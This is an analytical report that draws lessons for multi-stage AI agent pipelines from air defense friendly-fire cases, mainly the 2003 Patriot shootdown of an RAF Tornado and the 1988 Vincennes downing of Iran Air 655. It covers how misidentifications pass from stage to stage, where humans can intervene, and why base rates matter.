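# Lessons from Automated Air Defense Friendly Fire for Multi-Stage AI Agent Pipelines

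## How an automated air defense engagement works, and what an agent pipeline shares with it

Air defense systems find, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Computers do much of this work because a missile can arrive before a crew could plan an intercept by hand. Some of these systems have shot down aircraft on their own side, which is called fratricide or friendly fire. Some have also shot down airliners, which is a mistaken engagement but not fratricide. (An engagement lasts from the order to fire until the weapon hits, misses or aborts.) In the best-documented cases, the missile worked properly, but a computer or a person had already misidentified a radar contact, and the later steps relied on that identification.

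Software companies now build similar chains, called agent pipelines, in which each AI agent works on the output of earlier ones and at least one can take actions such as deleting files or moving money. Official investigators have reconstructed several air defense accidents step by step, down to what individual operators knew. Their findings can help designers of agent pipelines understand where someone could stop an early error and why such errors so often get through.

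### One radar contact, from detection to launch

Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted missile system, is a good example because the Army has released detailed manuals for it. A Patriot battalion controls up to six batteries, each with one radar and up to eight launchers. During a battle, the only crewed station in a battery is a shelter with two operators, each at a screen. One operator starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not fire on friendly aircraft. The battalion's tactical director and an assistant sit in a separate shelter, which has no radar and relies on data from the batteries and other units.

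The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) divides an engagement into nine events, from search to assessing whether the missile hit. The manual predates the software crews used in 2003 and omits the classified numbers, but it sets out who could do what at each step.

The battery's radar sweeps an assigned sector. When it detects an object, the computer opens a track, which is a running record of the object's number, position, speed and label. The battery's operators can narrow the sector or switch the radar off. Switching it off also destroys any of the battery's missiles already in flight. Narrowing the sector sends the battalion an alert but does not move the boundary lines on the battalion's map, so a director who misses the alert and does not call up the status page will still see coverage that no longer exists.

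Once the track is stable, the battery sends it to the battalion, whose computer compares it with tracks from other batteries, neighboring battalions and the brigade above. If the track matches one of these, the battery receives any label and history the object already had. If nothing matches, the computer opens a new file. This is a handoff, in which one stage, person or agent passes a result to the next, and a wrong match can attach one aircraft's history to another. The battalion assistant can order a recheck of a doubtful match, although the Army advised leaving the matching to the computer, which repeats it periodically.

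Classification uses radar data to determine what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The 1987 manual doesn't list it as a separate event, since Patriot then defended mainly against aircraft. Upgrades that began in 1988 let the system engage short-range ballistic missiles as well, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot. A later manual, the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, lists classification among the radar's functions, just before identification. Operators are supposed to add any outside information and context they have at this stage. In 2003 they often had little. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone", and that its closest connection, to its battalion,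 was sometimes weak.

Identification determines whether an object is friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. Patriot used a point system. An aircraft gained points for meeting friendly criteria, such as keeping to a safe corridor, and lost them for meeting hostile ones, such as entering a prohibited zone or jamming the radar. Every few seconds the computer totaled the points and labeled the aircraft friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. Peacetime, raised alert and war each had their own point values, so the same flight could get a different label when the setting changed. Operators at the battery or battalion could override the label manually, and so could the brigade. The Army preferred to leave labeling to the computer, which it considered faster and more consistent as long as crews had entered the criteria properly.

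IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military version, made a track a "true friend" regardless of its point total, even if an operator had marked it hostile. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is an enemy, because a broken transponder, a wrong code or a fault in the equipment that sends the signal can also cause it. The Defense Science Board said Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the 2003 war, and its members were puzzled that nobody had fixed a weakness already familiar from training exercises.

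Much of the identification is set up before any aircraft appears. Crews enter the corridors and zones during setup, preferably once, at the battalion, whose computer copies them to every battery. The Army had good reason for this, because batteries with different settings would put conflicting labels on the same aircraft. But it also means that agreement between batteries is weak evidence that a label is correct. If someone typed a corridor in wrongly, every battery that received the entry has the same mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several checks fail at once because they depend on the same faulty thing.

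A label is not yet permission to fire. That depends on the weapons control status, a setting through which commanders apply the rules of engagement, the orders that say when a crew may fire:

- Under "weapons free" the computer may engage both hostile and unknown tracks.
- Under "weapons tight", the default if nobody chooses a setting, it may engage only hostile ones.
- Under "weapons hold" it engages nothing by itself, though an operator can still fire on a hostile track.

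The computer never engages a track labeled friendly, and an operator must relabel such a track as hostile before firing on it. So under weapons tight, whether a track can be engaged depends almost entirely on whether it is labeled "unknown" or "hostile".

The computer then works out how urgent the threat from each eligible track is by taking the time the target needs to reach a defended site and subtracting the time a missile needs to reach the target. If an aircraft is 90 seconds from an airfield and the missile needs 60, the crew has 30 seconds to launch. The computer ranks the tracks by the importance of the threatened site and by time, and moves those with less than ten seconds left ahead of others in the same category. The calculation doesn't check whether a track's label is correct, so a friendly jet flying home to the airfield with a hostile label gets a deadline just as an attacker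 would. The people who might have questioned the label are then under pressure to act before the deadline.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

When a target reaches the head of the queue, the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if a person authorizes it, and in automatic mode unless a person stops it. In the 1987 design, a target in automatic mode had to stay on the queue for an "operator override time" before the computer could fire, which gave the crew time to intervene. The battalion could set this time anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds, and a setting of 0 left the crew no guaranteed time for review.

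Just before launch, the computer checks for late changes, such as a new label or a cease-fire order, and sends one last IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, and a valid reply in one of two other modes puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment is unavailable, the computer skips the query and continues the engagement. The query takes little effort and is useful because a transponder that was silent a minute ago may reply now. But it is the same kind of query to the same transponder, so an aircraft whose transponder has failed will fail this check too. After launch, the operators can still abort the missile in flight.

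An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode's control logic from Safeguard, the first operational US system against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once people gave the go-ahead, the computer mostly fought the battle, which was reasonable in a nuclear war, where the tolerance for risk is very high. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded air, where mistakes in classification and identification are much more likely.

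Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which a crew can influence an engagement. The 1987 manual does list many operator controls, including dropping a track, changing a label, ordering a cease-fire and altering the weapons control status. Hawley's point about real-time supervision still largely holds, because to use any of these controls on a particular track, an operator must first suspect, within seconds, that something is wrong with it.

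The sources conflict more plainly over policy. Hawley recalls that when Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance was not to use automatic mode. A 1987 U.S. Army manual called automatic "the preferred engagement mode", citing the expected intensity of future wars. The guidance may have changed in those three years. Hawley also remembers a school of thought inside the Army that favored automatic operation from the start, and the manual may reflect its influence. The manual is the better evidence for 1987 because it was written at the time, while Hawley was recalling the period thirty years later.

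The Defense Science Board found that crews in the 2003 war ran Patriot largely automatically and had learned to trust its software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but the war brought only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles, eight with clear success and the ninth probably so, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one mistake for every 20,000 friendly flights, a rate that would look excellent in most tests. Hawley instead counts mistakes as a share of the times Patriot engaged what it had classified as a missile, and gets two in 11. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful for deciding how far to trust a system when it is about to fire.

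### The same chain built from AI agents

Suppose a company uses three AI agents to guard its network. A monitoring agent reads traffic records and opens a ticket when traffic looks odd. An analyst agent reads the ticket and decides what is happening and who is behind it. A response agent reads that conclusion and can cut a server off from the network. One night, a scheduled backup copies a large database to a new address. The monitoring agent opens a ticket for a large outbound transfer, the analyst agent writes "data theft by an outside intruder", and the response agent cuts off the server, which also processes the company's orders.

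| Step | Patriot | Agent pipeline | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and tracking | Radar echoes become a numbered track | Traffic records become a ticket | An operator drops the track; an administrator closes the ticket |
| Classification | Aircraft or missile | Backup or theft | A person with outside information |
| Identification | Friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown | Employee, contractor or intruder | A person who overrules the label |
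| Decision to act | Control status, threat queue, authorization or override window | Company policy, approval request or delay | A person who refuses or objects in time |
| Action | Missile launch | Server cut off | The crew aborts in flight; an administrator reconnects the server |

The response agent works from a short conclusion and never handles the traffic records, much as a Patriot operator with a full queue works from a label. The company can have the agent ask before each action or let it act unless somebody objects, and these options closely match the two engagement modes. Each provides a checkpoint, which is a point in the chain where a person or a separate process can stop or correct an action before it takes effect.

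The two systems differ in some ways. Patriot used points with fixed values and output one of a handful of labels. An agent writes its conclusion in ordinary language, so it can include its reasons and doubts, and the next agent can check the original records if the designers allow it. That might make an early error easier to catch, or the agent's explanation might make the error more convincing. Mistakes on a network are also often easier to undo than a missile hit, although deleting a database that has no backup is just as irreversible.

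### The cases and their records

Most of the evidence comes from five shootdowns. They involved Patriot, Aegis (the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers), and Tor (a Russian-made short-range missile system that Iran operates).

| Date | System | What it hit | What it was taken for | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | Aegis, USS Vincennes | Iran Air 655, an Airbus A300 | Iranian F-14 fighter | 290 |
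| March 2003 | Patriot | British Tornado | Anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own signal | 2 |
| April 2003 | Patriot | US Navy F/A-18 | Ballistic missile | 1 |
| January 2020 | Tor, Iranian forces | Ukraine International Airlines 752, a Boeing 737 | Cruise missile | 176 |
| December 2024 | Aegis, USS Gettysburg | US Navy F/A-18 | Anti-ship missile | 0 |

Outsiders can check some of these cases better than others. The US Navy released its investigation of the Vincennes with classified passages removed. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. Only a short summary of the Defense Science Board's Patriot study is public, and the full report is classified. Hawley describes what an Army board concluded about the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown and where he disagrees. He knows the material well because he worked on the human factors assessment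 the Army requested after the two shootdowns, but he is not a neutral witness because he had warned of this kind of accident in a 1992 paper. Iran's civil aviation investigators published a final report on Flight 752, but they relied on the Iranian military's account of the missile crew's actions. The Navy's command investigation of the Gettysburg became public in late 2025, with redactions. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), it attributes the shootdown partly to rushed training and failed equipment.

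A larger and more recent incident is missing from the table. On March 2, 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in the first official account, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), which suggests ground-based missiles. But unnamed sources soon told The Wall Street Journal that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had downed all three jets, firing three missiles shortly after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). CENTCOM declined to comment while its investigation was open.

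The defense news site TWZ (2026) found some circumstantial support for the newspaper's report, since the damage to one jet and the survival of all three crews fit small air-to-air missiles better than heavy ground-launched ones. TWZ could not confirm the report, however, and Janes describes it as uncorroborated. In late September, the Brazilian aviation writer Valduga (2026) noted in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire and gives no cause. There was still no full public investigation in early December.

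If the newspaper's sources are right, a fighter pilot made the decision, and the case falls outside this report's subject. If they are wrong, the public record does not show which ground system fired, in which mode, or how the jets were labeled. Either way, the case gives no evidence about how an error moves from stage to stage. The same is true of a US F-16 whose pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", and a full investigation is under way.

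## How a friendly aircraft gets a hostile label: the RAF Tornado, March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado bombers were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent when a US Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Patriot system's computer had labeled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's crew had fired in self-defense.

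An RAF Board of Inquiry investigated alongside the US Army, using the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The published summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors. Only one, a dead transponder, was an equipment failure. The others involved rules, settings, training and missing connections, and nearly all existed before the Tornado took off.

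### The descent that matched a missile

Patriot's computer recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world. ZG710 met these criteria as it began its descent toward the airfield. The descent started at 23,000 feet, and the aircraft was about 16 miles from the battery when the Patriot missile hit, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). On the battery's radar, the Tornado appeared as a fast object losing height and heading straight for the crew, as an anti-radiation missile would.

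The Board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for a return to the base. Early reports, relayed in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), had wrongly said that it missed the zone cleared for returning aircraft. But the published procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries stood or which arcs their missiles covered, and the Board thought that ZG710 might have taken a different route if they had. Apparently nobody had compared the definition of a normal approach to the airfield with the definition of an attacking missile, which a different group had written.

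The Board wanted "much tauter" criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria would mislabel fewer friendly aircraft as missiles, but they might also miss an unfamiliar anti-radiation missile, and the crew may not survive that. Patriot's software for countering these missiles came in an upgrade that the Army tested in 1996. Its purpose was to "minimize vulnerability to those missiles", according to *PATRIOT PAC-3 Missile System*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. An engineer with that goal has good reason to set broad criteria.

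The Times reports that nobody fired an anti-radiation weapon at coalition ground forces at any point in the war. The crew could not have known that on the third day of the air campaign, so it would be unfair to judge the settings by it. The Board's criticism still holds, because it concerns information about Iraq's weapons that planners already had but did not use.

Better radar probably would not have prevented the shootdown. Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon's test office from 1994 to 2001, thought Patriot's radar was excellent and should be able to tell an aircraft from a missile. He was less sure that the software used the radar's measurements properly, as Boese reported in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Coyle was speculating, a month after the shootdown, but the Board's later finding about the criteria is consistent with his doubts about the software.

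### What the label allowed the crew to do

Patriot's assigned job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, it had no air defense role, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. If the computer had labeled ZG710 as an aircraft, even an unknown one, the jet would have fallen outside the battery's mission. Mislabeling it as an anti-radiation missile also gave the crew the authority to fire in self-defense.

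The battery was under "weapons tight", according to an article on ZG710 in The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal. That status limited fire to hostile tracks, which did not protect the Tornado because its track already had a hostile label. The British Board judged that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft. The rules could have required some evidence besides the classification, such as confirmation from another unit. Coyle made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, saying that if crews could not tell a missile from an airplane, "they need much more restrictive rules of engagement".

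After the system labeled the Tornado hostile, the crew still had to decide whether to fire. According to the Board, they had about a minute, though other accounts differ. Their training had taught them to trust the system and had covered generic threats, with little on Iraq's actual weapons or on spotting false alarms. Patriot's IFF equipment queried the track and got no reply, and the crew fired. The US investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

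The Board found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have changed the label by itself as the Tornado's flight path changed. The computer had based the label on a short stretch of the descent, and the crew fired before the rest of the descent could show that the match was wrong.

The crew also had little other information. Their battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached their battalion by radio through a neighboring battery that had voice and data links. They could pass messages this way, but they could not see the wider air picture. The Board thought that with a better picture they would have been more likely to recognize ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. This is more plausible because, according to The Cove, the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a connected crew might have noticed that their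 "missile" was flying as one of a pair.

It is hard to know how much to trust that, because the Defense Science Board found that air defense systems throughout the theater were poorly linked and poor at matching one another's tracks. A fully equipped battery might not have seen the pair clearly either. Still, the wider picture was the main source of information that depended on neither the battery's own radar nor ZG710's transponder. After the war, an Army lessons-learned briefing obtained by Government Executive urged that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units".

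### Silence as evidence

The Ministry of Defence summary concludes that a Mode 4 reply from ZG710 would have prevented both the classification and the launch. It was sensible to include a missing reply among the criteria, because missiles carry no transponders and so never reply. But how strongly a missing reply indicates a missile depends just as much on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply, which they often did in 2003.

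The Army briefing rated electronic identification as having "low reliability". Past exercises and tests in the region had shown that crews could positively identify too few aircraft and that there were "too many points of failure". One was that so many radars sent queries that transponders became overloaded and jammed. The Defense Science Board's low opinion of Mode 4 is consistent with these findings. Friendly aircraft commonly failed to reply, yet under the criteria a missing reply counted as a sign that an aircraft was hostile.

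The transponder's silence also counted twice, first as part of the profile that produced the missile label, and then as a second failed query that the crew had to rely on before firing. A timeline in McCarthy's *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), an MIT thesis on the accident, puts this second query after the classification. Because the transponder was dead, the query was bound to fail again, but that failure could easily have looked like independent confirmation.

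The battery might also have identified ZG710 through Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. But it had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which the Board counted as a contributory factor. The Board suspected that the missing links to battalion had made the codes harder to get. Mode 1 would have helped if the fault was in Mode 4 alone, but the Board thought the aircraft most likely failed to respond because its IFF had a power supply failure, which could well have disabled both modes.

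The Tornado's crew had no way of telling that anything was wrong:

- Ground crew tested the Mode 4 equipment before engine start, and it passed.
- An RAF missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft reported no fault with this one.
- The navigator checked the IFF switches at the appropriate times, which confirmed their position but not that the transponder was transmitting.
- The cockpit had a warning light for IFF failure, but certain power failures did not trigger it.

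Yet the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered a single query during the entire mission. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed IFF, but a crew had to know about the failure to use them. (The Board also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading.)

People at the air base thus took the lack of a fault report to mean that the transponder worked, while people at the battery took the lack of a reply to mean that the track was hostile. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended two changes to address this. After take-off, every aircraft should complete a challenge and response with a control authority, so that only a reply counts as a pass. Engineers should also modify the Tornado so that the cockpit warning comes on in every failure mode.

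The official accounts differ in emphasis. CENTCOM publicly concluded that the transponder failure caused the misidentification. A reply would have prevented it, but tighter criteria or a connected battery might have too, and the Army had known for years that transponders often fail to reply. To a system designer, the transponder failure is the least surprising item on the Board's list. McCarthy takes a similar view in a thesis that draws on the work of the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson. In her approach, accidents in complex systems come largely from interactions between parts, and can happen even when every part works as designed.

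### The base rate

How far to trust a hostile label also depends on how many hostile objects are present. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties (single flights by one aircraft) and nine enemy missiles, or roughly 4,600 friendly flights per missile. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) counts 11 US engagements, so the two mistaken shots made up 18% of engagements, although they equaled about 0.005% of sorties.

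Bayes' rule explains how both can be true. In words, the chance that a track labeled "missile" really is a missile equals the share of all tracks that are missiles and get the label, divided by the share of all tracks that get the label, rightly or wrongly. Write M for a missile, F for a friendly aircraft and L for the label, and read P(M | L) as the probability of M given L:

P(M | L) = P(L | M) × P(M) / [P(L | M) × P(M) + P(L | F) × P(F)]

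If we count each sortie and each missile as one track, P(M) is 9 in 41,009, or about 0.02%. Suppose the computer recognizes every real missile, so P(L | M) is 1. The chance that a track labeled as a missile really is one then depends only on P(L | F), the rate at which friendly flights get the missile label.

| Friendly flights labeled as missiles | False labels in 41,000 flights | Share of missile labels that are correct |
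|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 8 | 52% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.09 | 99% |

Under these conditions, nearly half of the computer's missile labels would be false even if it identified 4,999 of every 5,000 friendly flights correctly. For 99% of its missile labels to be correct, it could mislabel only one friendly flight in about 450,000. The third row matches the two shootdowns of 2003. It probably understates the real system's error rate, because it counts only the false labels on which somebody fired.

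By the same rule, a missing IFF reply proves little. Suppose, for illustration, that one friendly aircraft in ten fails to answer. Silence is then ten times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, so it multiplies the odds of a missile by ten. If those odds started at 1 to 4,600, they are now 1 to 460. A crew would need much stronger evidence from the flight profile to conclude that a missile was more likely, and the broad criteria could not supply it. Coyle described the base rate in the Los Angeles Times: "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British".

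Sorties are only a rough count of the chances for error. Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several, each of which could track them repeatedly. About 60 batteries were deployed, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions", which would make the error rate per observation far lower than 0.005%. Descents toward a battery by aircraft whose transponders were not replying were presumably much rarer than sorties, so the error rate among them would be much higher, but no public source gives their number. The starting odds that a track is a missile also vary, and are higher during an Iraqi barrage than on a quiet night.

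The 18% figure doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on how one counts flights. But it comes from only 11 cases, two of them errors, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2% to 52%.

It also combines two labels with very different records. When crews fired at what they believed were ballistic missiles, they were right nine times and wrong once. They fired once at a supposed anti-radiation missile, and it was ZG710. If The Times is right that nobody fired such weapons at coalition ground forces, every anti-radiation missile label in the war was false. In the formula, P(M) for that label was then zero, so a more accurate computer or better criteria could have made the label rarer but not correct.

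The same calculation applies to the network-guarding agents from the previous section. If the company has 4,600 legitimate data transfers for every theft, and the analyst agent mistakes one legitimate transfer in a thousand for theft, the response agent will receive between four and five false reports for each true one. The analyst agent would still classify about 99.9% of all transfers correctly.

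### Warnings before the war

There were signs of trouble before the Tornado incident. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in the 1991 Gulf War, which people attributed to classification and identification problems in automatic mode. In an official 1995 report, Coyle traced problems in joint tests partly to the services' use of different message formats, terminology and track-matching methods.

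In later tests, with pilots flying real planes and soldiers operating Patriot, the system kept targeting friendly aircraft on the test range. Coyle told CBS News that crews would have shot some down if they had been using real missiles. A US Joint Forces Command spokesperson told Boese that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000 and produced "simulated, unintended engagements of friendly forces" in an exercise in April 2002, less than a year before the war. CBS-11 News (2004), a Texas station whose reporter had accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, found that friendly aircraft had shown up as incoming missiles at a Patriot unit in Jordan in the months before the invasion. Nobody had alerted other Patriot operators or the coalition's pilots.

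The Joint Forces Command examples are the strongest of these warnings because they come from the organization responsible for the exercises, but they do not specify whether the error lay in classification, identification or the matching of tracks. Coyle was well placed to know, though he spoke to CBS after the shootdowns. None of the accounts includes the number of friendly aircraft Patriot handled correctly, so we cannot calculate an error rate from them. Hawley made the clearest statement about classification, writing in his 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot's automated engagement logic was prone to misclassifying tracks.

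By Hawley's account, the Army's response was incomplete. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, including more artificial intelligence, but information about the weakness never reached operator training, tactics or the units' standing procedures. Users still believed that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the known classification errors but never tested whether they could. It was therefore relying on the crew that fired on ZG710 to catch a fault that, if Hawley is right, nobody had told them about.

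Part of the explanation is that money and attention went to defense against ballistic missiles. The Pentagon had spent $3 billion since 1991 on improving Patriot's ability to track and destroy them, Government Executive reported, citing a congressional study. Coyle thought that telling friend from foe "clearly was not a priority" in the equipment's development. Hawley adds that evaluators tended to write off human performance problems as training issues to be fixed later, and that most were never fixed. The Army's procedures made this easy. Program managers had to produce a plan to correct any equipment fault that a test exposed, but if evaluators reported a training fault to the commands responsible, those commands did not have to reply.

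The tests were also too small. During Patriot's initial operational testing, only one flight simulator was available, so evaluators could test only one battery at a time, according to a later Pentagon test report, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*. The report called for testing in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, sensors and weapons. If Patriot shoots down one friendly aircraft in every 20,500 flights, as it did in the war, testers would need about 14,000 flights for an even chance of seeing it happen. The exercises of 2000 and 2002 warned the Army of several errors, presumably in far fewer flights, which suggests that they posed harder problems than an average day of the war.

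Change after the war was slow. Around 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the failings of 2003, but Hawley's team found that fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". In a later tracking test against a realistic anti-radiation missile target, the operator assigned the label by hand, but operators also made procedural errors, according to *PATRIOT/MEADS CAP*, another Pentagon test report. DOT&E saw a marked improvement over 2002 in how well Patriot worked with other systems, but it still listed its call for testing in large joint exercises among the recommendations the Army had not resolved.

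## How facts get attached to the wrong aircraft: USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, July 1988

In the Tornado case, the computer mislabeled the aircraft. The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes, by contrast, tracked Iran Air 655 accurately from takeoff until two missiles hit it on July 3, 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. But the crew believed they were firing at a diving F-14 fighter, partly because they had attached facts about other aircraft to the airliner's track.

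The fullest record is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). It contains a report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with comments from General George Crist, who headed CENTCOM, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Aegis taped the radar data and most operators' actions at their consoles, so investigators could compare what the screens displayed with what people remembered. However, they could not extract data from the consoles of the captain and two senior officers beside him. Nobody taped the ship's internal voice circuits either, so almost everything known about what the crew told one another comes from their own later accounts.

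### Seven minutes, on tape and from memory

That morning the Vincennes, a US cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military jets. Its route led almost straight toward the ship. Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airport, and US intelligence had warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend. An operator labeled the new track "unknown, assumed enemy".

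| Iranian time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What the crew did, reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | An operator looks for the flight on the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | Radio warnings begin |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The captain announces that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
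| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire; two operators later recall a descent |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Altitude reports to the captain are still correct |
| 10:24 | 12 | 12,370 | The captain hears that the aircraft is descending and orders the launch |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Missiles leave the ship; one operator recalls 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |
| 10:24 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

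The tapes show no descent before the missiles hit and no speed above 385 knots. The airliner's transponder transmitted the same civilian code, 6760, throughout.

The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. At 10:20 the forward gun jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun at them, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the control room.

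### A signal from the runway

Only military aircraft used IFF Mode II, while both airliners and military aircraft used Mode III. Aegis queried aircraft automatically and attached each reply to a track. It recorded only Mode III for the airliner.

The identification supervisor also had a separate unit for querying aircraft by hand, which accepted replies only from a chosen distance. When he selected the airliner's track just after takeoff, this set the unit to the distance of the airport at Bandar Abbas. The setting did not follow the aircraft, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew toward the ship, the unit kept accepting replies from the airport.

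At about 10:20 the unit displayed Mode II, code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The weather that day was bending radio signals along the sea surface, so they traveled farther than usual. He listed an F-14, an F-4 and a C-130 transport as possible sources, so the signal may not have come from a fighter.

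The supervisor announced the code and a "possible F-14" over the internal circuit. Within the same minute, Rogers's air warfare adviser told headquarters that an Iranian F-14 was inbound, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen. Both left out the word "possible", and nobody listening knew which distance the unit had been set to. The tactical information coordinator, who helped maintain the air picture, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. That should have raised doubts, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III too, so the crew could treat the reply as consistent with an F-14.

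Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the regional commander in Bahrain, agreed to the plan to fire and told the ship to warn the aircraft first. His approval was a checkpoint, but he had no live data link and could not verify what the Vincennes told him, so he was judging the same mistaken identification as Rogers.

Crowe thought the IFF mistake made little difference, because without it the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crist wrote that the mistaken report convinced the key air defense staff that they were facing an F-14. Crowe may be right about the rules, but Crist's point matters more for what happened next, because people who are sure they are watching a fighter will interpret later information differently.

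Several operators remembered a civilian code of 6675 instead of 6760. Fogarty attributed this to imperfect recall, but one of the operators said he had written 6675 on his console shortly before the missiles hit. If so, the error happened during the engagement, and another aircraft's reply could have caused that one too.

### The airline schedule

Flight 655 was on the schedule that the Navy had sent to its ships five days earlier. It flew every Tuesday and Sunday. On Sunday, July 3, it was due to leave at 9:50 but took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late.

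The identification supervisor consulted the schedule when the track appeared. According to Samuel Cox, the Navy's director of history, the officer coordinating air defense had asked for the check and was told there was no such flight. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, blames the darkness of the control room, a time-zone change between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late departure. A reference entry from EBSCO counts four time zones in the area where the ship was operating. Shuger, in *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?*, adds that nobody had written the flight times on the status boards or entered them in the computers. A crew member had to search through hundreds of printed pages while the aircraft approached. (Shuger had served as a naval officer in the Gulf.)

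It is hard to say exactly how the time zones misled him. Cox times the ship's actions by a clock half an hour behind Iran's. By that clock, the airliner took off at 9:47, and its schedule listed the departure as 9:50 Iranian time. If the control room used the same clock as Cox, a sailor who ignored the time difference would have found an almost perfect match, while one who converted the times correctly would have found a flight that should have left 27 minutes earlier.

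A matching flight in the timetable would have been good evidence that the track was an airliner, but failing to find one proved as little as the Tornado's missing IFF reply, because flights run late and people misread timetables under pressure. Yet Crowe listed the late departure among the reasons the aircraft looked suspicious.

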